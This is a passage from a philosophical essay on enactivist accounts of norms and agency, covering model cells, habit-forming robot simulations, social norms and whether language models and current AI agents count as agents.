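Barandiaran and Egbert chose the constants that fix the cell's limits. If A decayed twice as fast, the lowest food level at which the cell could live would rise from 1.095 to about 1.55, and the cell that was stable at F = 1.4 would die. A defender can answer that chemistry sets these rates in a real cell, so a modeller who estimates them is describing a limit that exists anyway. This is a good answer for real cells, but the simulated cell has no chemistry to describe and metabolises nothing. Whether a simulation could have norms at all is a separate dispute.

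Two of the four regions also depend on assumptions outside the equation. Any cell with some A left would recover if food could rise high enough quickly enough, so the terminal region exists only if something limits the food. If food cannot exceed 2, a cell below A ≈ 1.09 cannot recover, but if food can reach 5, the cut-off is about 0.40. A starving cell also never quite reaches A = 0, because near the end it loses about half its remaining A every 0.7 units of time.

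Barandiaran concedes that a real cell would probably die well before reaching zero, for example because it could no longer repair its membrane fast enough. Central to McShaffrey and Beer's account is the distinction between dying, a process in which a living organism takes part, and death, the moment when it crosses a limit. An organism dies long before its chemistry settles into equilibrium with its surroundings.

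The difference matters for a cell that swims towards rich food while its A is still falling. If A would eventually recover, the cell survives under the original equation. But if the membrane fails when A drops below some level, and A drops below that level before recovering, the cell dies. Between the paths that stay above this limit and those that cross it is one that just touches it. McShaffrey and Beer trace such paths backwards in time to obtain what they call a mortality manifold, the surface that separates starting conditions leading to survival from those leading to death. They have carried out the full analysis for a chemical network, for a swimming cell with the same physiology and for two interacting cells. But their method takes the limits as given, so it does not remove the first of the two faults.

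*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, an earlier paper by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, does try to remove it, using a glider from the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a computer world in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that keeps re-forming itself one square further along a diagonal. According to the project page, *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life*, the researchers first define the glider's organisation and then derive every form in which that organisation could exist. The limit of viability follows from this derivation, so nobody has to set a threshold. A sceptic could still point out that the researchers decided which organisation counts as a glider.

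A deeper difficulty is that the equation for the cell contains no membrane. It describes a substance that makes more of itself, and a chemist could use it for a stirred tank with food flowing through. *A Matter of Time*, by López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), a proposed general theory of agency, argues that autocatalysis alone makes a system self-promoting but not self-preserving. Barandiaran presents the single variable as a simplification of a fuller network, in which one of the reactions also produces membrane molecules that enclose the rest. That network is closer to autopoiesis, but the equation leaves out the membrane, so the model cannot show that self-production creates norms. An engineer could calculate the smallest steady thrust that would keep a satellite in orbit, and enactivists would not say that the satellite had a norm of its own. We can use the calculation to find what a cell's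 norm requires if the argument from self-production has already shown that the cell has one.

### When a part malfunctions

Barandiaran later used the same model to explain what it means for a part of an organism to malfunction. He argues against an account by Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, on which a part malfunctions only if a regulatory mechanism acts to move the organism into a new regime and the part does not change as required. In their example, the nervous system prepares the body to run from danger, but a coronary artery cannot widen enough for the extra blood. Barandiaran objects that this account does not count a narrowed artery as malfunctioning when it harms its owner at rest. It also does not count a nervous system that never signals danger as malfunctioning, unless some higher mechanism regulates that system.

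He proposes comparing what a part does with the normative field. For the cell that needs food to rise by 0.1 per unit of time, an intake mechanism that raises it by only 0.05 is subfunctional, because it works in the right direction but too slowly. A mechanism that lowers the food supply or changes it at random is malfunctional, and one that does nothing when the cell needs it to act is nonfunctional.

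The field shows that the supply is inadequate but not which part is responsible. The channels in the membrane may be blocked, or the cell may be swimming badly. Barandiaran suggests varying each part in turn, within its physical range, to find out which change would make the supply adequate. A failing part is harder to identify when another part compensates for it. When one kidney fails, the other works harder and keeps the blood clean, so at first nothing seems to be wrong. He answers that the overwork eventually scars the healthy kidney, and that this damage shows that the other one is failing.

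In this paper Barandiaran redraws the cell's diagram with different numbers, so the lowest food level for life is about 4 instead of 1.095. His argument needs only the tipping point and the regions around it, so it doesn't depend on either figure. He also describes a variant in which a cell that eats too much bursts. If it bursts at a low enough level of A (below 3.65 with the original constants), it can't reach any stable living state and so has no viable region. Such a cell survives only by alternating between eating too much and eating too little. Barandiaran suspects that real organisms are more like this than like a cell that can rest at a safe equilibrium, which is why he defines the norm as avoiding disintegration rather than reaching safety.

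He denies that norms are extra causes inside the cell. The figure of 0.1 describes what would have to happen for the cell to go on existing. It appears nowhere in the cell's chemistry, and only the actual intake of food has effects. This should reassure critics who suspected enactivists of adding a mysterious force to biology, but it will disappoint those who wanted the norm itself to explain why the cell moves.

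### Goals as the maintenance of viability

Some researchers hope to define goals by stability alone, without self-production. Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the basin of an attractor, meaning the set of states from which it settles into the same final condition. The model cell meets this description at 7.57, but it also meets it at zero, which is an attractor at every level of food. The definition therefore implies that a starving cell has death as its goal, which is implausible.

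Heylighen limits his definition to systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium, so that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl does not count as having a goal. This would presumably exclude the dead cell too. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) questions the restriction because it also excludes the creatures of Lenia, a simulated world whose moving patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness but have no explicit energy variable. The paper suggests that the shape of a basin and related properties might be enough to measure goal-directedness, but leaves the question open. The model cell gives some reason to doubt that they are enough. Its two stable states have the same mathematical status, and one of them is the cell's goal because the cell still produces itself only in that state.

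López-Díaz and Gershenson build this into their definition of goal-directedness, which is the tendency of an autonomous organisation to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that support its viability. They exclude systems that merely relax to equilibrium, as well as machines whose goals come from a designer. They also think goal-directedness falls short of agency. A system can keep returning to a viable state through restorative dynamics alone. The model cell does this when some of its A is removed and its chemistry makes up the loss without any swimming.

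Barandiaran and Egbert also require an agent to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of future events, using an internal organisation that it produces and maintains itself. This is stricter than Di Paolo's adaptivity. A cell whose swimming depended on A would respond to a drift towards starvation, but they built the link between metabolism and movement into the model, and no reaction in the cell makes or repairs it.

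## Norms that do not serve survival

Only starvation can harm the model cell, so its norm concerns only food. Animals and people pursue many things that do not help them survive, and some that kill them. A female octopus usually stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies at about the time they hatch. People fast, climb mountains and smoke. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), an article on using enactive ideas to design artificial agents, treats staying alive as the minimum that organisms care about, and traces many human desires to social and cultural ways of living.

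An enactivist who allowed only metabolic norms would have to call a smoker's thirtieth cigarette of the day a mistake, because it doesn't help her survive. It may well be a mistake, but that doesn't explain why going without it would in some sense be bad for her.

### Patterns of activity with their own norms

Di Paolo proposed a remedy in the same 2005 article that introduced adaptivity. The argument from self-production depends mainly on a process being self-sustaining and precarious, meaning that it would stop if it no longer sustained itself. A pattern of behaviour can have both features, as metabolism does. Di Paolo therefore suggested that any self-sustaining, precarious pattern of activity can bring its own norm, by which things go well when they let the pattern continue.

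One of his cases was adaptation to goggles that distort vision. Wearers at first miss a cup when they reach for it, but after enough practice they move about normally. This adaptation depends mostly on the wearer's own movement. Around 1960, the psychologist Richard Held and his colleagues found that people who walked around in prism goggles adapted, while people pushed around in a wheelchair hardly did, though later experimenters did get some adaptation from passive wearers. The goggles upset the fit between how the wearer moves and what the wearer sees, and the wearer's own activity restores it. They do not endanger the wearer's metabolism, since a helper could feed and guide the wearer for weeks.

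Addiction is another example, and a clearer one because it can work against the body. Smoking changes the smoker so that she feels bad without a cigarette and better after one, which leads her to smoke again. A missed cigarette is a failure by the norm of the habit, even though smoking one is a small failure by the norm of her metabolism. This conflict makes it harder to argue that the habit merely borrows its norm from the body.

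### The mind as an ecology of habits

Enactivists use the term sensorimotor autonomy when patterns of perception and action, rather than a metabolism, maintain themselves in this way. Barandiaran defines a habit as a loop in which certain mechanisms keep a pattern of behavior stable and the person keeps those mechanisms stable by performing the pattern. A commuter turns left at the bakery because her brain has a tendency to turn there, and turning there maintains the tendency. The street is also part of the loop, since she could not keep up the habit if the council closed the road.

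Many psychologists use "habit" in a simpler sense, to mean a response that a stimulus triggers with a certain probability. In their standard example, rats have learned routes to several sources of water. A rat that is short of salt should go to the saltiest water, but a rat acting from habit takes the most familiar route. On the usual view, the rat is behaving like a crude mechanism, but Barandiaran holds that the habit gives the rat a norm of following the familiar route, which does not come from its need for salt.

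In a 2017 article, Barandiaran described mental life as an ecology of habits that support one another, compete, and depend on a shared body and surroundings. In his account, norms arise from how well these habits fit together. Smoking may go with morning coffee and with breaks among colleagues, so that each habit helps sustain the others. If the smoker takes up running, her smoking and running undermine each other. Something is then going wrong by the standard of the whole network, even if neither habit is likely to end soon.

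A norm for the whole set of habits improves on a separate norm for each habit, because a habit can flourish while harming the others. But it does not determine which habit a smoker who runs should give up, since her remaining habits would be consistent if she stopped either one. Stopping smoking would be better for her metabolism, but the point of sensorimotor norms was that they need not depend on metabolism.

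### A simulated robot that forms habits

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a simulation to show how such patterns could arise. They compared its mechanism to a path across grass. People prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short.

The robot's state at any moment consists of its sensor readings and motor settings. With two light sensors and two wheels, this state is a point in a four-dimensional space, and Egbert and Barandiaran scaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves, it leaves records called nodes. Each node stores a position in this space, the velocity at which the state was changing there, and a weight. When the robot comes near that position again, the node affects its motors in two ways. It pushes them to change as they changed before, and it pulls the state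 back towards familiar territory. The overall effect is a weighted average over the nodes:

dμ/dt = Σ ωd(v + a) / Σ ωd

Here μ is the motor state, v is the motor part of a node's stored velocity, and a is the motor part of the pull towards the node, leaving out any pull along the direction of the stored velocity. (The 2014 article misprints the formula for that last step, and Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*, give the right one.) The factor d measures closeness. It is 1 at the node and practically zero at a distance of 0.1. The factor ω depends on the node's weight, w, which changes like this:

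dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The −1 makes every node fade steadily, and the other term restores a node when the robot visits it. With their constants, a node gains weight whenever the robot's state is within about 0.054 of it, and a new node that the robot never approaches again loses half its influence in about 440 units of time.

Under the equations, when the robot repeats a simple loop at a steady pace, the nodes keep their weight only if the loop is shorter than about 0.7, on a scale where the full range of one sensor or motor is 1. On a longer loop the old nodes fade, but the robot adds new ones wherever the existing nodes have become too faint. The new nodes record the same movement, so a habit can outlast the nodes it started with, much as a living cell outlasts its molecules.

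In the first experiment, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light on it. For 20 units of time, an outside controller made it oscillate on one side of the light. When the nodes took over, the robot continued to oscillate at about the same speed, width and distance from the light. Egbert and Barandiaran then moved it back to where it had started, and it soon resumed the oscillation.

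Next they put a two-wheeled robot in a square arena and trained it for 100 units of time to approach a light directly, wiggle towards it, or avoid it. Every 50 units they moved the robot to a random place. The robots kept up versions of what they had learned, including the wiggle, for longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without visits.

The last experiment matters most here, because nobody trained the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran gave it 5,000 nodes generated from 100 random walks through the space of possible states. They started it many times from random positions, let it run for 100 time units, and compared the last 25. They sorted the paths by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot kept tracing a square with rounded corners around the light. All five patterns kept the robot within a fixed range of distances from the light, although nothing in the simulation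 rewarded this. Robots with other random nodes formed habits that kept them away from the light, and some had habits of both kinds. Not every pattern lasted. One robot turned in tight loops that each brought it slightly nearer the light, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

This robot has no metabolism, not even a simulated one, and the light is neither food nor a danger to it. Any norm that its habits have must therefore come from the habits themselves. The path across the grass is a reason to doubt that they have one. Nobody thinks that things go badly for a path when the grass grows back, even though the path also sustains itself and would vanish if people stopped using it. The path even seems to pass the test that Gambarotto and Mossio use to exclude the water cycle, since it channels people's walking and exists only because their walking renews it.

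An enactivist could answer, as with the candle flame, that the path is not adaptive. But it isn't clear that the robot's habits are adaptive either. The pull towards familiar states brings the robot back after a disturbance, which looks like regulation, but it does not respond to the danger that a habit will die out. Since the formula takes a weighted average, a faded node counts for less than a fresh one nearby, so a weakening habit loses influence to competing habits just when it most needs repeating. Egbert and Barandiaran left the question of whether habits are adaptive for later work. They also left open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether it requires a whole ecology of habits that regulates itself.

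Another doubt is whether real habits are precarious. Most people can still ride a bicycle after ten years without riding one. The skill may weaken without practice, but it doesn't break down as a starving cell does.

### Norms between people

Much of what people care about depends on other people. In 2007, De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended the enactive account to social life with the idea of participatory sense-making. In their view, a social interaction takes place when two or more autonomous agents regulate their dealings with each other, all remain autonomous, and the interaction becomes autonomous itself. Heras-Escribano and colleagues report that conversations and dances count, but bumping into someone on a busy street does not.

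De Jaegher and Di Paolo's best example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side to let the other pass, and then both step back. Neither wants this to continue, but it does because each person's correction prompts the other's. The encounter can therefore have a pattern of its own that conflicts with what both people are trying to do.

The norms of a conversation can similarly conflict with what a participant wants. Someone may want to go home but stay for a few more exchanges because walking off in mid-sentence would be rude. Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2015) traced language to this tension between the norms of individuals and the norms of interactions. They treated speaking as a form of social agency, in which people regulate themselves, each other and the interaction between them. They developed the idea in their 2018 book *Linguistic Bodies*. In it,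 the organic body and the body of sensorimotor habits come first, then the body that interacts with others, and only then the linguistic body. A person who has become a linguistic body lives by norms she learned from others, such as how to apologise or keep a promise, and has to work out her own way of meeting them.

Some norms may have nothing to do with staying alive. A person can apologize badly, or an actor can get a line wrong, without shortening anyone's life.

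### Whether only social practices contain norms

Heras-Escribano and colleagues agree that social practices contain norms, but deny that organisms have norms if they have never taken part in such a practice. Their main example is Wittgenstein's imagined pupil, who learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004. He protests that he is going on as before, because he took the instruction to mean adding 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and so on. His interpretation fits every example the teacher gave him.

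Heras-Escribano and colleagues compare the pupil's private interpretation with sense-making. On the enactive account, an organism's own way of responding to a stimulus meets the norm if it helps the organism keep itself going. The pupil can keep himself going while writing 1,004, so the account seems to imply that he has made no mistake, although everyone can see that he has.

They think that a creature can violate a norm only if it can realise that it has gone wrong, and that people acquire this ability when others train them. In their view, this does not require someone to be watching at all times. Robinson Crusoe could name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, since another person could in principle learn them.

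An enactivist can accept most of this for arithmetic. Metabolism does not distinguish 1,002 from 1,004, and Di Paolo never implied that it did. The standard belongs to the practice of counting, which lasts only as long as people keep counting alike and correcting one another. Participatory sense-making was meant to cover practices of that sort. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde wrote in 2009 that even when a norm comes from society, the individual always internalises it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues reply that we can tell whether someone is following a rule without looking for an inner copy of it. They seem right, though something must have changed in the pupil once he starts to get the sums right.

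The objection is harder to answer for individual habits. A bacterium that swims towards poison dies, but a pupil's habit of adding 4 after 1,000 does not harm itself. As long as the pupil keeps it up, the habit succeeds by its own standard. Barandiaran's ecology of habits helps, because this habit will disrupt the pupil's other habits when the pupil tries to pay for something. But a recluse who never pays for anything might have no habits for it to disrupt.

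The example is based on a more general claim that norms cannot rest on facts of any kind. According to Heras-Escribano and colleagues, someone who says that a bacterium is searching for sugar is interpreting its movements, not describing them. They had argued earlier, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), that explaining some living processes by dispositions can be more illuminating than claiming that all such processes are normative. An enactivist could grant that the bacterium is disposed to swim up a gradient and still ask why it is bad for the bacterium when the gradient leads to poison.

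The general claim that no facts can ground a norm is also hard to reconcile with its defenders' description of norms as natural phenomena at the level of communities, since it rules out grounding norms in facts about training and punishment. They do say that a community's agreement is not enough to settle what is correct, and that the community's role is to introduce people to the possibility of being wrong. But that makes it less obvious that only a community could play this role. A cat that falls short of a shelf may crouch for longer before its next jump without being taught to. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would presumably see only a change in the cat's dispositions, because the cat has no idea of a correct jump.

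Not everyone who draws on Wittgenstein sees a conflict. Hutto, in *Enactivism, From A Wittgensteinian Point of View*, argues that enactivists fully agree with many of Wittgenstein's later remarks, though he defends radical enactivism, not the branch built on autopoiesis. *Enactivism and Normativity* looks for common ground in gestures of approval and disapproval in matters of taste. Someone who winces at a wrong note reacts immediately and bodily, but the note is wrong only within a kind of music people had to learn. Heras-Escribano himself later worked with Barandiaran. Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019), in *Towards modelling social habits*, start from Barandiaran's definition of a habit and propose to model social habits with evolved robots.

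### How evolution shapes what animals value

The octopus that starves beside her eggs fits none of these cases well. Nobody taught her to guard them, and she broods only once, so she cannot have built up the pattern through lifelong repetition. She does, however, clean the eggs and fan them with water for weeks, and each bout may help bring about the next.

Di Paolo remarked in the 2005 article that evolution can shape the processes that generate values towards ends such as care of offspring. Natural selection favours octopuses whose eggs survive, whether or not the mothers do. On his account, this influences a mother's body and nervous system, and so which self-sustaining patterns she is likely to fall into, but it doesn't by itself give her a norm. A fairly small change in the animal can replace one set of priorities with another. When the biologist Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands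 from brooding octopuses in the 1970s, they stopped brooding, began to eat again and lived much longer.

The habit simulation has the same division of labour. Egbert and Barandiaran fixed the robot's body, its surroundings and the rules for its nodes, which limited the habits it could form but didn't determine which ones it formed. Under the same rules, some robots circled the light and others stayed away from it. In an animal, evolution sets many of the limits that they set by hand, and growth, learning and other animals add more.

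Some goals are hard to describe as the continuation of any pattern. A crossword solver wants to get the answers right, though her habit continues whether or not she does. A woman who writes a will wants something to happen after all her habits have ended. Enactivists can point to practices that outlast her, such as inheritance and family life, but she may care about her daughter without caring about the practice of inheritance.

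Di Paolo's proposal therefore explains more about how a norm could arise than about what the norm will require. If the proposal is right, a system with its own norms must contain some activity that sustains itself but could fail to do so. That activity might be feeding, smoking, guarding eggs or keeping promises, and the proposal doesn't determine which. It also leaves open how far the builder of an artificial agent could influence which activity it is, as evolution did for the octopus.

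## Whether language models and AI agents meet the conditions for agency

If a habit can have a norm of its own, an AI system might not need a metabolism to be an agent. Enactivists need a test that works for both bacteria and software to find out whether any current AI system is an agent.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), proposed one. They thought most existing definitions of an agent were too loose. A well-known AI textbook, for example, required only that one can view the system as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, and a thermostat does both. What the definitions had in common was the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". Barandiaran and colleagues drew three conditions from it:

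- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, and not only its surroundings, drives the exchange between them.
- Normativity: the system regulates that exchange by norms that come from its own organisation.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. They do not require an agent to be alive, so an AI system does not fail merely because it is not an organism.

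A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water, which gives it individuality. It drives its exchange with the water, because its swimming changes how much sugar reaches it. It also acts according to a standard that comes from its own metabolism, because it swims in a way that tends to keep that metabolism going.

The individuality condition is meant to prevent a regress. If a system is one thing only because an observer treats it as one, we still need to know what makes the observer one thing, and a second observer would raise the same question. A desk, a lamp and some papers make up a "workplace" only for the person who works there. A robot's parts hold together physically, but what belongs to the robot still depends on what its designer finds useful. A bacterium is one thing without an observer because it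 makes its own boundary.

Interactional asymmetry proved harder to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird steers with small movements of its wings while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too. A woman diving into the sea and a woman falling off a cliff interact with gravity and the air in nearly the same way on the way down, but only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask what changes the conditions of the interaction:

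dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. Q stands for the conditions that shape the exchange, such as whether the diver has rock under her feet. The equation for p adds the asymmetry, because the system's own state changes some of these conditions during some period T. The diver's muscles push her off the rock, and then gravity can pull her down.

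They tried the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

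A patient's tremors come from her own body but don't serve any of her own norms. When a mother cat moves her kitten somewhere warm, the warmth is good for the kitten by its own standard, but the mother produces the movement.

### A language model, condition by condition

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the test to language models, using OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in 2020) as their example. They chose it because its release was a turning point for the field and later models largely build on the same principles.

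GPT-3 splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through 96 blocks of calculation, which give each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. About 175 billion parameters determine the calculation, and using the model does not change them.

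The parameters come from training. A training program feeds the model the beginning of a passage, such as "Elephants don't play", and compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows, "chess". It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many adjustments, developers train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

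It is hard to say which part of a language model system would be the individual. Barandiaran and Almendros consider the text passing through the model, the set of operations that transforms it, and the hardware. The operations stay the same whatever the text, and the hardware works the same way whether it runs a language model or a payroll program. None of the three makes or repairs itself by producing text. People train the model, store copies of it and replace failed chips. A bacterium would soon lose its membrane if its chemistry stopped, but a language model is unchanged after a month without use.

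The model fails the normativity condition for a related reason. Its developers choose the measure of error used to train it, and nothing happens to it if an answer is wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute its apparent purposefulness to its training. People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful writing, and later training keeps that output within limits people find acceptable.

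They also argue that a model never detects its mistakes unless prompted, although it can often find them when asked. This seems out of date, since they describe "reasoning" models, which developers train to write out and check intermediate steps. But the normativity condition depends more on where a standard comes from than on how well the system can apply it. A spelling checker finds mistakes but has no norms of its own, while a bacterium that swims towards a useless molecule fails by its own norms without detecting the failure.

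In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and, separately, whether its criteria come from the system itself. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. They think that such a program does evaluate itself. A controller such as a thermostat registers only its current distance from its target, whereas a reinforcement learner can assess a whole course of action by its results. But a designer writes the reward function, so the criteria come from outside. In their view, reinforcement learning meets one of these two requirements for normativity, and language models meet neither.

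Language models and reinforcement learners differ less than this suggests, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too. If learning from reward amounts to self-evaluation, a language model does some self-evaluation during that stage of training. It receives no more reward once the developers fix its parameters and release it, but the same is true of any reinforcement learner after its training stops.

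Rafiee and Sutton also describe attempts to make the criteria less external. Some programs generate their own reward when they get better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others set themselves new goals based on what they have already managed to do. These programs choose what to practise, but a designer decided that getting better at prediction should count as success. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no AI system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

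Language models only partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare its response to something rolling down a slope. However, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that writes a plan before answering changes some of the conditions under which it produces the answer. Developers strengthen this effect by adding stored notes, tools such as web browsers, and other models that criticise the output.

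They also cite the model's lack of norms as a reason it doesn't fully meet the asymmetry condition. That seems to count the same failure twice, since by the 2009 paper's standard a tremor meets this condition without serving any norm. They could instead rely on that paper's claim that individuality is a precondition for the other two conditions, since without an individual there is nothing for the activity to originate from.

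### Habits in a text and norms in a conversation

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a network of habits, like a metabolism, could make something an agent. However, a model's tendencies do not look much like habits, because they neither grow stronger with use nor fade without it. Something like a habit is more likely to be found in the text the model is producing. Barandiaran and Almendros note that language models often give repetitive responses. When a model repeats a phrase, the repetition becomes part of the input and can make further repetition more likely. The pattern depends on its own repetition to continue, much as a habit does on the enactive account.

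Yet it would be odd to say that the repetition is worse off when the model moves on to another topic. Nothing in the pattern responds when it is at risk of ending, so an enactivist can exclude it by requiring adaptivity. Human habits would then have to meet the same requirement, and it is still unclear whether they do.

People also acquire norms by taking part in conversation, but Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that a chatbot does not take part in the necessary sense. They think claims about the linguistic abilities of these models rest on two false assumptions. One is that a language is complete and stable, so a model could capture it. The other is that a dataset can contain everything essential about a language. On the enactive view, language is something people do together, and a transcript leaves out much of it, such as gestures, hesitations and what people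 choose not to say.

Birhane and McGann identify three features of human language that they say language models lack. It is embodied, because people speak with voices, faces and hands. It is participatory, because an utterance is only part of a joint activity and depends on other people's responses. It is also precarious, because the activity can break down, with consequences for those involved. For example, a job candidate has to answer the question, behave as an interview requires and get on with the interviewer, and an answer that helps with one of these may cause trouble with another. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models, at least in their present form, cannot be linguistic agents in the way people are.

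Lack of embodiment is the weakest of the three objections, since someone could connect a model to a robot, or to a camera and a voice. Participation is harder to assess. A chatbot and its user each respond to what the other says, but if the conversation goes wrong, the user may be hurt or misled, while the model has no standing to lose or relationship to repair. Birhane and McGann think that the simplest real linguistic activity is more like playing with a baby who can't yet talk than like producing grammatical sentences. On this view, a chatbot's fluency is no evidence that it is close to real linguistic activity.

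Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as a "library-that-talks". They think users' experience of having a conversation with it is genuine, although only the user is an agent. People can hold imaginary conversations with absent friends by supplying the other side themselves, but a chatbot's words really do come from outside the user.

### The systems of 2026

By 2026, AI agents could work on a task for hours, keep notes from one session to the next and write much of the code behind their successors. Researchers have done little to test systems with all these abilities against the conditions for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros discussed earlier versions of the memory and planning tools, and they thought it too early to say whether language models could operate even as if they were agents. The conclusions below extend their reasoning, but they did not draw these conclusions themselves.

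Long runs make the biggest difference to interactional asymmetry. A user might ask an agent to find out why a program is slow. The agent opens files, runs tests, reads the error messages and drops its first explanation for another. It may also change the settings of the computer it is working on, which affects what it can do next. The user's one-sentence request explains very little of this. If a bird can be the source of its gliding even though the wind carries it, it is hard to deny that the agent drives this exchange, provided the agent counts as an individual.

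Giving a language model stored notes lets its past activity affect it, but does not make it produce itself. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model is not even directly affected by its own activity. This is no longer true once a system reads its old notes, and two copies of the same model could come to behave quite differently because they have written different notes. Still, the model does not need the notes to work, though it has less information if someone deletes them, and the notes will still be there if nobody runs the model for a year.

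A defender of AI agency could reply that the agent is a run of the model, not the stored model. A run can end when it reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, but some systems summarise their earlier work so that they can continue. A system that detects that it is near the limit and writes a summary in time appears to recognise and counteract a danger to its own continuation, which is close to Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity.

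This seems to be the strongest objection to the weak claim that current AI systems are not agents in the enactive sense. The best reply applies the test Gambarotto and Mossio used to exclude the water cycle, which is whether a system renews the structures that channel its activity. The run depends on the model's parameters and on the chips, and it renews neither. It is like a candle flame that could trim its own wick but could not make one. Relying on something external doesn't disqualify a system, since a plant relies on sunlight it can't make, but everything that makes the run this particular kind of process comes from outside it.

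A model that writes code for its successor is producing another system, even if this sounds more like self-production. Autopoiesis does not depend on reproduction. A cell would still be autopoietic if it never divided, and a mule maintains itself as well as a horse does, although it can hardly ever have offspring. The code also does not help to maintain the model that wrote it. An error in the code may make the successor worse, but it brings the original model no nearer to breaking down.

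If the boundary of the system is drawn widely enough to include the company that builds the models, each process does help to sustain the others. An AI company uses its models to write software, sells access to them, and spends the money on electricity, chips and staff, who then build new models. But the self-maintaining system would then be the company, and the model would be one of its parts. The company also includes people who already have their own norms.

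### Whether training counts as selection

Like enactivists, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that norms can exist in nature without anyone imposing them. But in the rival account she gave in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a norm depends on a history of selection, not on whether the thing is maintaining itself now. On her view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps to explain why there are hearts today. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, so we can say it has failed. Similarly, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, even though very few do.

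Training might be a history of this kind. Suppose part of a network tracks open brackets in computer code, and it is there because tracking them reduced the error during training. One could then say that its function is to track brackets, and that it malfunctions when it miscounts them, whether or not anyone notices.

One objection is that selection requires a population of varied individuals, some of which leave more copies than others. Training usually alters a single network, and it calculates which way to change each parameter instead of trying out variants. But the philosopher Justin Garson has argued that a trait can also get a function by lasting longer than its competitors, without being copied, and some training fits this account better. In one method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model produces several lines of reasoning for the same problem, and these variants at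 least compete, because the training program rewards each according to how it compares with the rest.

If this argument works, training also gives a reason to doubt Gambarotto and Mossio's claim that selection can operate only on organisms that already keep themselves alive, because training applies something like selection to networks that do not.

Still, the norms training would provide fall short of what an enactivist means by agency. On Millikan's account, tin openers have functions too, because manufacturers go on copying designs that open tins. A blunt tin opener fails to do what it is for, but this failure isn't bad for the tin opener. The norms may also differ from what users expect. If training rewarded answers that people found convincing, a convincing falsehood might meet the standard training created.

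The selected-function account could show that a network can malfunction in its own right, regardless of what its present users want. It does not show that the network is an individual, or that it regulates its behaviour to meet the norm. Someone who relies on Millikan could accept only the weaker claim about malfunction and still deny that all of a network's norms are projections by its users.

### Lower thresholds and larger systems

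Other philosophers think the enactive conditions are the wrong conditions for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that there is a good case for calling a language model an agent if, as many cognitive scientists have held, having a mind means drawing suitable inferences from representations of the world. They reject that view because it does not distinguish a system's actions from other things it causes.

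Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want to keep that distinction without requiring life or consciousness. They begin with people and the higher animals, and say that what such an agent does depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can act, and its surroundings. The agent's actions change all three. It begins with goals that nature or a designer has given it, but it must be able to form new ones. For example, some octopuses learn that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, and may then start to look for those fish when they go hunting.

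This test reverses the usual enactivist conclusions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not count a single-celled organism as an agent, because its reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism it is, not on its own experience. A swimming bacterium does compare the current sugar level around it with the level a few seconds earlier, but that is very little experience to draw on. An artificial system, however, could qualify as an agent.

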